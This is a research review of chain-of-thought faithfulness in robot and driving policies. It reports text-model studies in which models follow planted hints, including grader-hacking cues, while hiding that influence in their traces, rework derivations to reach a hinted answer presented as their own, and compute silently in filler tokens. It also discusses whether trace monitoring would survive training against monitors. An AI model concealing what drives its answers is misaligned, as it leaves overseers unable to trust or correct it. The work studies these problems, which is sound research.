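# Chain-of-thought faithfulness in robot policies: which findings from text models carry over

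## What faithfulness means and how robot policies reason in text

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot or vehicle motion. Researchers have trained some of these policies to write a short passage of reasoning, or reasoning trace, before they move, a practice known as embodied chain of thought. For example, a policy might write that the gripper is now holding the cream cheese and should lower it into the bowl. The trace is faithful if it is the real reason for the motion that follows, as a reader will naturally assume.

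The written reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a policy tested mostly on a simulated tabletop arm, does not always match what the robot does. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched the policy's reasoning traces for phrases that commit to grasping or releasing an object. They then used the simulator's record of the gripper's width to check whether the fingers opened or closed by more than 2 millimetres over the next ten motor steps. After a trace that committed to a release, the fingers opened in 8.7% of cases and closed in 23.7%, nearly three times as often. In the remaining cases they hardly moved.

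One explanation is that the text plays no part in producing the motion. Another is that the text affects the motion, but not through its meaning. A more mundane possibility is that some traces describe a release due a few moments later, which the count includes as a failure.

### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects the process that actually produced the answer or action. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They describe a language system with an extra component that learns from example explanations to write text about the main model's decisions. The component learns to produce convincing text, but nothing guarantees that the text matches how the main model reached its decision. When an explanation has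 legal consequences, they argue, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case. A safety driver who relaxes after reading that the car is slowing for a pedestrian faces a similar risk if the explanation is unfaithful.

Nobody can directly observe how a network makes a decision. Every test of faithfulness is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions, and results vary across tasks and models, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, notes. Researchers studying text-only models have mostly tested faithfulness through interventions, in which they deliberately edit the trace or the input and hold everything else fixed.

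A trace can be faithful and still be wrong about the scene. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) test separately whether a driving trace is right about the world and whether it connects to the driving action. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) show a robot arm with the task of picking up a screwdriver. Its trace labels a hammer as the screwdriver, and the arm reaches for the hammer. The trace is wrong about what is on the table but, as far as anyone can tell by watching, it correctly explains why the arm reached for the hammer. A trace can also describe the scene perfectly and have no bearing on the motion. Karnik and colleagues use "correctability" for whether one can detect and repair bad reasoning as the policy writes it, and "actionability" for whether the repair then changes the motion in the intended direction.

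In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves task performance. A trace that improves performance is not necessarily faithful. For example, training a network to write about where objects are might improve its internal representation of the scene, and the arm would then perform better even if its motor commands never drew on the written words.

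Reasoning-action agreement is the property most easily mistaken for faithfulness. It measures only whether the observed motion matches the trace. A red light in the camera image can separately cause a sentence about stopping and the braking itself, so the two will always agree even if the sentence has no effect on the braking. Foutter and colleagues call agreement necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. In their example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the policy writes that the adjacent lane is clear, that the dashed centreline permits crossing, and that it will change lanes. If those reasons produced the manoeuvre, erasing the tree from the image should make the car continue straight. If something else produced the lane change, the trace is a post-hoc rationalization, however well it fits the motion. Agreement therefore doesn't settle whether a trace is faithful, but disagreement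 counts against faithfulness if the trace and motion are compared at the right time.

### From camera image to motor command

A VLA policy first turns its inputs, including camera images and the instruction, into tokens, the numerical units that a language model processes. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's driving policy, which turns one camera image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens. A language-model backbone takes in all the input tokens and generates the trace one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. An action decoder then turns internal states, and sometimes the trace, into an action chunk, a short run of motor commands issued at once. DeepThinkVLA's chunk has ten steps of seven numbers each, three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. The arm carries out the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the policy begins a new trace.

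Write o for the observation (the images, the instruction and any record of recent motion), z for the trace and a for the action. Foutter and colleagues factor the policy as

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) p(a | z, o)

In words, the probability of a trace and an action given an observation is the probability of the trace given the observation, times the probability of the action given both the trace and the observation. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) start from the same equation in *DeepThinkVLA*. They argue that the second factor is easier to learn than a direct map from images to motion, because the trace has already worked out which step comes next. That is a hope about training, which the equation does not guarantee. The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any policy, including one in which p(a | z, o) equals p(a | o) and the trace has no effect on the action.

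Because the second factor includes o, the policy can compute its motion directly from the images without using the trace. Visual habit can be strong enough for this. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) documents a policy that grasps at empty air where an object usually sits, and that follows nearly its usual path when the instruction is a string of random letters. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning policies bypass their traces in practice, even for a single model. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) concludes that Alpamayo 1.5 largely bypasses its trace, whereas Nguyen and colleagues find that the trace has a strong causal effect on the model's actions.

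Foutter and colleagues also write down what a policy without the bypass would look like. They split the trace into a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a "meta-action" z₃ such as yielding or turning right, and let each stage depend only on the stage before:

p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₂) p(a | z₃)

Here the observation can affect the motion only through the text. If "lane keeping" is overwritten with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the cameras show. None of the policies described below has this structure, and it is hard to see how a practical one could, because the words "turn right" do not specify how sharply to steer and the decoder has to get the shape of the kerb from the cameras. A more workable standard would be that the trace determines the decision and the observation supplies the geometry.

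Interventions are awkward to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues check consistency instead. They check five links: observation to description, description to justification, justification to meta-action, meta-action to final trajectory, and justification to final trajectory. They prove that a policy obeying the strict chain would pass every check, assuming the checker makes no errors. They acknowledge that passing every check doesn't prove a policy obeys the chain, because a policy can write perfectly consistent traces while computing its motion through the bypass.

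### How the trace reaches the motion in four policies

Zawalski and colleagues built their method, ECoT, on OpenVLA, an open policy with 7 billion parameters that divides each dimension of motion into 256 bins and represents each bin as a token in the language model's vocabulary. The model first writes a trace with fixed fields: the task restated, a plan, the current subtask, a movement phrase such as "move left", the gripper's pixel position, and the names and bounding boxes of objects. It then outputs the action tokens in the same stream. The trace raises the output from 7 tokens per step to 350, so for most of their robot trials the team held its high-level parts fixed for five steps at a time. A given movement may therefore rest on a plan written several steps earlier.

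ECoT links its reasoning text closely to its motor commands, because the same weights and attention produce both. But that attention also covers the image tokens, so the action can draw on the image directly as well as on the written plan. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could write a plan and "still deviate from it when choosing the final action", though they add that traces and actions often correlate strongly in practice.

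DeepThinkVLA keeps one network but changes how it produces the motion. Yin and colleagues reason that language suits word-by-word generation, while the components of a motor command can be generated together. Once the trace is complete, the system appends 70 slots, one for each number in the chunk, that contain only their position. In a single pass, every slot attends to the images, the instruction, the whole trace and all the other slots, and the network selects one of 2,048 values for each slot.

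Training has two stages. The policy first imitates annotated demonstrations, then goes through reinforcement learning in simulation, where it gets a reward for finishing the task and a small extra reward for keeping the trace in the right format. Neither reward depends on the trace's content, so a policy that writes about releasing an object while closing its gripper loses no reward as long as the object ends up in the right place.

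Alpamayo R1 and its successor 1.5 use a separate, smaller network as the action decoder. While a transformer processes a token, it stores two vectors for it, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look it up; the store is the KV cache. In each layer of the action decoder, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action tokens attend to their own keys and values and to the full cache of the matching backbone layer. The decoder works by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. In training it sees a mixture of a recorded action a and random noise ε,

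aₜ = t a + (1 − t) ε

and learns to predict the direction from noise to action, a − ε. When driving, it starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the predicted direction. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how each pass updates all the action values in parallel. The result is 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which a simple vehicle model converts into a path about six seconds long.

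The cache holds the images, the car's recent motion and the trace, so the design lets the decoder bypass the trace. Each trace token's stored vectors also carry visual information along with the word, because the token attended to the images while the backbone was generating it. A decoder can therefore attend to the trace without using its meaning. The same is true of DeepThinkVLA's slots.

Alpamayo's backbone learns to write the trajectory as 128 discrete tokens right after the trace, as in ECoT, but on the road the separate decoder steers and those tokens are not used. NVIDIA also blocks the decoder's training signal from flowing back into the backbone, so at that stage steering errors do not affect what the backbone learns to write. A later round of reinforcement learning rewards consistency between trace and action. Nguyen and colleagues, who worked from the public weights, describe version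 1.5 as the same architecture with a stronger backbone, more data and further reinforcement learning aimed at this consistency.

*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts a bottleneck between text and motion. The driving policy compresses the camera views and a memory of earlier frames into a limited set of tokens. A language model then answers a series of questions about the scene, the important objects and the right driving action, and these answers serve as the trace. A final question prompts the model to output one special planning token, whose internal vector is meant to accumulate everything so far. A generative planner turns that vector into candidate trajectories.

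ORION's planner receives no images, but ORION is not a strict chain, because its language model has access to the scene tokens when it computes the planning token. Scene information can therefore bypass the reasoning text inside the language model. However, Fu and colleagues train the whole system jointly, so the trajectory error reaches the language model through the path that NVIDIA blocks in Alpamayo.

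### Where the training traces come from

Robot datasets record images and motion. They rarely record reasons, so other models write the reasons afterwards.

For ECoT, Zawalski and colleagues ran a chain of existing models over Bridge V2, a collection of 60,000 demonstrations that people recorded by steering a robot arm remotely. One model described each scene and another drew boxes around the objects. A script picked one of 729 template phrases to describe how the arm moved over the next four steps. Google's Gemini 1.0 then received the instruction, the scene description and the movement phrases, and wrote a plan, a subtask for each step and a brief explanation of each movement. Gemini therefore wrote the reasons after the movements had been recorded, but training teaches the policy to write the reason before it moves.

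Yin and colleagues selected keyframes where the gripper opened or closed and had a large cloud model write up to 50 words of reasoning and a next subgoal for each. A smaller model trained on those answers annotated the frames in between, and the two models annotated 273,465 frames in total. The prompt defines a subgoal as the change from one keyframe to the next, so a subgoal such as placing a bowl can cover many ten-step chunks before the gripper has to open. That probably explains why Karnik and colleagues saw many release phrases with no finger movement after them, but it does less to explain why the gripper closed.

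NVIDIA took the most care to limit hindsight. Its team had noticed that annotators of earlier driving datasets saw the entire clip, so they could cite causes that came after the decision. For Alpamayo's Chain of Causation data, a human annotator first sees only the two seconds before a decision and marks anything that could matter, such as a stopped car or the colour of a light. The tool then reveals the next six seconds, and the annotator picks the driver's decision from a fixed list and writes a trace that cites only the causes already marked. The decision label therefore still depends on footage of what the driver did next. GPT-5 labels most of the data using a similar procedure, and human-verified labels make up around 10%.

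For ORION, Fu and colleagues had the vision-language model Qwen2-VL write driving commands and the reasoning behind them. They gave it the current frame and the five before it, plus the exact positions and speeds of the relevant objects from the simulator. Some of that information may not be visible in the images the policy gets.

Newer datasets follow the same pattern. In *EgoLAP* (2026), the labelling model receives the images and the robot's upcoming command, and must write a rationale "without copying action magnitudes or reciting the command". In *Act with Intent* (2026), a teacher model receives a recorded segment of about 1.6 seconds and writes the intent behind the recorded behaviour, with instructions not to mention the video.

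A training trace is thus one model's account of why a person, or an earlier controller, moved as they did. The account may be excellent, but it can't record how the new policy decides, because that policy didn't exist when the trace was written. The model that writes the trace is in a similar position to Jacovi and Goldberg's explanation-writing component. A policy could still come to rely on its traces during training, but imitation alone doesn't particularly encourage this.

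### The LIBERO tasks and displacement error

Much of the evidence on robot arms comes from *LIBERO* (2023), a simulated benchmark of household manipulation tasks. Three of its suites each have ten tasks that differ in only one respect. A fourth has 100 mixed tasks, with 90 for pretraining and 10 for testing, and the test set is called LIBERO-Long. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists the instructions and reports that each task comes with 50 successful demonstrations.

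| Suite | What differs between tasks | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | where the target bowl sits | move the black bowl beside the ramekin onto the plate |
| LIBERO-Object | which object to move | put the ketchup in the basket |
| LIBERO-Goal | the goal only; objects and layout stay the same | open the top drawer and put the bowl inside |
| LIBERO-Long | several things at once, over more steps | put two different mugs on two plates |

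LIBERO-Goal is relevant to any study of traces because its scene looks the same for all ten tasks, so the policy can tell which one to do only from words.

Yin and colleagues report 97.0% average success on these suites, which leaves almost no room for a better trace to improve performance. Karnik and colleagues therefore used LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant. The full benchmark varies camera angle, the robot's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout; they changed textures and lighting and added distracting objects. *LIBERO-PRO*, another variant, removes objects and garbles instructions to expose memorised motion.

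Driving studies more often report average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between a predicted path and a reference path, usually the one a human driver took. With T points on the path, aₖ for the predicted position at point k and aₖ* for the recorded one,

ADE = (1/T) Σₖ ‖aₖ − aₖ*‖

Policies like Alpamayo can sample several paths for the same scene, and papers then often report the minimum ADE, which is the ADE of the sample closest to the recorded drive. ADE penalises any departure from that drive, even a safe one. For example, a car that passes a parked van on a slightly wider line than the human driver did scores worse. Many ADE figures are also open loop, so the policy makes a single prediction from recorded input, whereas in closed-loop tests its own motion changes the next camera images.

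## The tests used on text models and what they found

A multiple-choice answer is easier to score than a path through traffic, because a researcher can change one thing, ask again and see whether the text model picks a different letter. Some researchers add a cue to the question and check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. Others edit the trace and check whether the answer changes. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, because the first measures whether the trace mentions an influence and the second measures whether the answer depends on the trace.

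### Planting a cue in the question

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* established the planted-cue test in 2023. In one version, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and wrote a detailed argument for it. Their traces never mentioned the ordering. Accuracy on a suite of reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%.

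The test compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the cue. If the answer switches to the cued option, the cue presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist treats the experiment as a test of a simple causal picture in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. That picture looks wrong when a cue changes the answer but appears in none of the traces.

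In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. They planted six kinds of hint in exam questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU and the graduate-level GPQA, and counted only the cases where the hint changed the answer. The disclosure rate, the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint, was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to exploit hints, and the models then mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

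In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double what Chen and colleagues measured. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and a possible update to the model explain the difference.

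The results depend heavily on how faithfulness is defined. Young scored every case in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a pipeline searched for phrases that refer to the hint, such as "professor said", and passed only the unmatched traces to a panel of models.

| Hint | What the model sees | Disclosed, by Claude's judgement | Disclosed, by phrase search and panel |
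|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | it supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | a Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | the automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | unauthorised access to the key revealed this letter | 79.4% | 88.4% |

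The sixth hint, which always puts the target option first, changed too few answers to compare. For the professor hint, the two scoring methods give results 43 percentage points apart. They also rank the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh of the 12 by Claude's judgement and first by the pipeline. The methods treat a trace differently when it mentions the professor but then argues as if the professor's opinion had made no difference.

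This test can also mislead because Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a model whose answers vary between two options could give the hinted one by chance. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a more careful design that collects four independent answers to each question without the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) disputes the inference that a trace is unfaithful if it omits a hint the model used. A network's computation is spread across many layers and positions, so any short text about it must leave things out. An unmentioned hint may therefore mean that a trace is incomplete rather than wrong about the process. Zaman and Srivastava applied the hint test to three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of cases unfaithful. When they replaced the traces in those cases with three dots, the answer changed more than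 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one. Some of the traces labelled unfaithful were therefore helping to determine the answer.

They also sampled repeatedly to see whether a model that omits the hint once will mention it on another attempt. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B had a roughly 0.9 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a 13% chance per attempt would give about the same figure if attempts were independent. At that rate, someone who reads a single trace would usually see no mention of the hint. For the metadata hint, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

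Their most useful result is that a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They found this using causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of the hint's effect that passes through the trace from the part that bypasses it. The hint biases the argument in the trace, which then helps produce the answer, but the trace omits the deciding factor. Whether to call such a trace unfaithful or incomplete is partly a matter of definition, but either way it misinforms a reader who wants to know why the model chose its answer.

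### Cutting and editing the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the trace while keeping the question unchanged. They mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned as an assistant. They collected 100 traces for each question on eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of today's reasoning models.

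In the truncation test, the model answers from progressively longer portions of its trace, starting with none and adding one sentence at a time. If it gives its final answer however little of the trace it has, the reasoning looks post-hoc. The score is the area above a curve showing how often the truncated and full traces lead to the same answer. A score of zero means truncation never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the model relied more on the text.

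In the inserted-mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally chose the correct answer, 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, found that this was not an option and chose 4.67%. A model that relies on its trace should change its answer in this way.

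| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
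| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The main finding is that the effect of writing a trace varied widely across tasks. It changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three school-science tasks. Reliance on the reasoning also had little to do with benefit, so functional reasoning and faithful reasoning can differ even in ordinary benchmark data. On LogiQA the model relied heavily on its reasoning but gained only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag the reasoning made it worse.

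Both tests can underestimate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. A model may reach its conclusion in the second sentence and spend the rest of the trace checking it. Cutting the later sentences then won't change the answer, even though the model relied on the early ones. When a mistake is inserted, a model may notice and correct it as it continues, which is good reasoning, but the test counts this as ignoring the text. Lanham and colleagues also judged that at least 80% of the edits contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth may not have tested anything.

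The filler test checks whether the words in a trace matter, or whether the trace helps only because its length gives the network more positions at which to compute. Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with strings of dots of various lengths and found no gain in accuracy over answering immediately. For some years this was good evidence that models did not do useful hidden computation while producing meaningless text.

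Some recent models, unlike earlier ones, answer more accurately when given meaningless filler text. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer competition problems immediately, with or without a run of counting numbers before the answer. The numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and dots or nonsense Latin worked about as well. The effect varies between models. On generated arithmetic problems, filler raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 43.2% to 56.8% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%. *Reading Between the Dots* examined the internal vectors that two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, store at the filler positions. Swapping these vectors between problems also swapped the answers, which shows that the vectors carried computation that did not appear in the visible text. Better performance with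 a written trace therefore doesn't prove that the model used what the trace says.

Paraphrasing tests whether a model hides information in its choice of words or punctuation. Lanham and colleagues had a second model reword the opening sentences of the trace without seeing the question, and the original model then finished the trace. They left the ending alone because it usually states the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, which counts against a hidden code. But paraphrasing can't lower accuracy much on a task like ARC Easy, where the model scores 96% with no trace, so unchanged accuracy is informative only on tasks where the model needs the trace.

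A model may not be following the argument in its trace even if paraphrasing the trace doesn't change its answer. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports that shuffling the sentences of a trace barely affected accuracy across eight model configurations and three datasets. Shuffling individual words lowered accuracy substantially, but shuffling blocks of three words instead recovered much of the loss. Sentence order should matter more if the model were working through a derivation. The results are consistent with a model that uses relevant phrases wherever they occur in the trace.

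Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with a trace than without one. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters did so more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the answer changed less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. They concluded that more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examined whether that pattern holds beyond a single family of proprietary models. The concern in its title is serious, because a measure of this kind may partly reflect how good a model is at the task.

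### Reasoning a model needs and reasoning it adds

The truncation test is hard to interpret on easy questions. Someone who knows that seven eights are 56 can still write out the sum, and crossing out the working won't change their answer or show that the working was dishonest. Similarly, the 175-billion-parameter model already answered 96% of ARC Easy correctly without a trace, so a trace could change very little.

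*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports this reading. Answers that are the same with and without a trace occur mostly when the model already has a strong belief about the answer. Unfaithful reasoning is more likely when that belief is weak. Counting unchanged answers therefore mostly identifies cases where the model is confident, and these are not especially likely to be unfaithful.

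Researchers now distinguish two roles for a trace. In reasoning as computation, the model can't get the answer without intermediate results, so it has to write them down and read them back. In reasoning as rationalization, it already has the answer and adds an argument for it. The two roles can mix: *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which models solved a problem by a shortcut and followed the written steps at the same time, with the two routes converging in later layers. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that an answer that changes when someone edits the trace doesn't show that the model used only the trace, or that it wrote down everything that mattered.

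The simplest way to measure how much a model needs its reasoning trace is to compare its accuracy with and without one, but this comparison can mislead. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 scored 79% on judging whether a text is positive or negative when it could reason, and 3% when told to answer directly. The paper takes this as proof that the model depends on its reasoning, and rules out a formatting problem after trying three answer formats. But guessing would give about 50% on a two-way choice, so a score of 3% suggests that the model mostly failed to return a usable answer, not that it was unable to judge sentiment.

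Emmons and colleagues (2025) used the distinction to predict that a model can't follow a hint silently if it can use the hint only by working something out in text. They tested this on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. A simple hint puts a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. A complex hint gives a rule, such as (X + D) mod 4, where letters stand for numbers starting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder after dividing by 4 is 2, which corresponds to option C.

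Dhoot and colleagues measured silent influence as the rate at which a model chose the hinted option without acknowledging the hint, minus the rate at which it chose that option with no hint present. For simple hints, the difference was above zero in every model, ranging from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it dropped close to zero in most models and fell to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 0.17, although it received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but nearly always wrote out the calculation.

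For a simple hint, the judge required the trace to refer to the supplied answer, but for a complex one it required only that the trace show the calculation. An overseer can easily spot a trace that works out (X + D) mod 4 in the middle of a chemistry question, but the trace can meet this standard without giving the reason for the arithmetic. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that fails to decode a hint from one that decodes it but doesn't follow it.

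Whether a model needed to write a trace to decode a hint depended on both the model and the task. For hints based on multiplying long numbers, writing a trace raised GPT-5.5's decoding accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points and Opus 4.8's by no more than 12. Even when models could decode a hint without a trace, they usually wrote out the steps. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit, and warn that it might disappear if developers trained a model against a monitor that reads its traces.

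They also tracked one open model family, OLMo 3, through successive stages of training and saw added reasoning develop. After training to imitate example responses, the model followed simple hints 19% of the time and concealed this in 43% of those cases. It often derived the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the hinted answer, and openly switched to the hinted one. After preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse responses, it followed hints 15% of the time but concealed this in 57% of those cases. It now tended to rework the derivation until it reached the hinted answer, then present the result as its own. A final round of reinforcement learning cut hint-following to 10% without significantly changing the concealment rate.

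A robot policy that can pick up a bowl without writing a word is closer to the simple-hint case, where silent influence is possible.

### Contradictions without a planted cue

Planted cues are open to the objection that ordinary prompts rarely contain hidden answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) avoided such cues in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by asking ordinary comparison questions twice, with the two items swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned from the hemispheres and said no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it argued that the comparison means little for places on different continents, and again said no. Each trace is passable alone, but the two contradict each other.

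They built 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten responses to every question from each of 15 models. A pair counts as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differs by at least 50 percentage points, the model leans towards yes or no on that type of question, and the errors go in the direction of that lean. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

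Ambiguous questions could produce the same pattern, and to some extent they did. Earlier versions of the study found rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, before Arcuschin and colleagues tightened their filter. Rewording a question may also change which facts the model recalls, so that its stated reasoning is faithful but starts from different premises. They reply that some pairs use the same facts and change only the argument, and that the lean towards yes or no can be partly detected from the model's internal state before it starts writing. In the median model, though, 52% of the flagged pairs involved altered facts alone. The recall explanation is harder to exclude for those pairs, even if the errors look suspiciously convenient for the answer given.

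The same team examined proofs for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem is to find every n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking tried a single example for n = 2, wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. In a fresh conversation, it recognised the step as invalid. A bad proof can still be faithful, since the model may have guessed in just the way the text suggests, but here the model also claimed an examination that appears nowhere in the trace. In all three model pairs tested, the reasoning version took such shortcuts less often.

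A model's answer can depend on something as simple as the order of a list, even when nobody chose that order to influence it. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list and explained that the show was a big hit. Only moving the title revealed that its position mattered. The model chose it in 30 of 30 responses when it came first and in four when it came last.

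### Unfaithful traces that still inform

The question pairs work only when the model gets one version wrong, so a model that answers every question correctly will pass, however it produced its answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that planted cues have the same problem, because they stop misleading better models. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that planted cues still provided some signal in October 2026.

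Their alternative is to ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. One model decides, say, whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's verdict on a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

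(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

or the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Across 18 models the score ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from the model itself also helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same verdict. The main experiments used explanations addressed to users, but reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

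Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, a car will hit one of two groups of pedestrians. GPT-5.2 let it continue into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the pedestrians' sexes were swapped. However, an explanation can predict behaviour well even if it had no part in producing it. Predictive accuracy tests whether the text reflects the model's criteria, while truncation tests whether the model uses the text, so neither result can replace the other.

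In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. Developers can then ask whether the scratchpad holds enough information to catch dangerous behaviour, and METR's experiments suggest that it might. This is a reasonable standard for spotting a model planning an elaborate attack, but it is less helpful for explaining why a model made a quick, easy choice, since such choices hardly need a scratchpad.

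### Disclosure rates in 2026

Current reasoning models mention planted influences more often than the 25% and 39% reported in early 2025, at least when the cue is blunt and the definition of a mention is generous. The rates fall when the cue is subtler or the definition is stricter. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's leanings, such as political views, and then asked for an opinion. The information came from the user's message or from a tool the model called, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history.

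Gema and colleagues also required more than a mention of the preference. The trace had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when the identical text came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when they could read it. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce a separate measure, the share of all responses that followed the preference without stating the decision to do so. On that measure, the gap between user and tool changed by at most 7 points. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave higher disclosure rates for every model but found the same overall pattern, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than any single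 percentage. Robot policies mostly get their cues from raw camera images, which resemble the conditions in which the text models disclosed less often.

*Did the Model Use That?* showed frontier models a user's suggestion that might change their answers, then required them to fill in a line stating what they had relied on. The models almost always formatted the line correctly, so formatting errors do not explain their low scores. Elsewhere in their responses, they disclosed a suggestion that had influenced them in 0–3% of cases, or 7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These figures cover what models tell the user, and a private trace may contain more. Young found keywords related to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but 28.6% of final answers. Young attributes this gap to systematic suppression, although final answers are also much shorter and so have less room to mention the hint.

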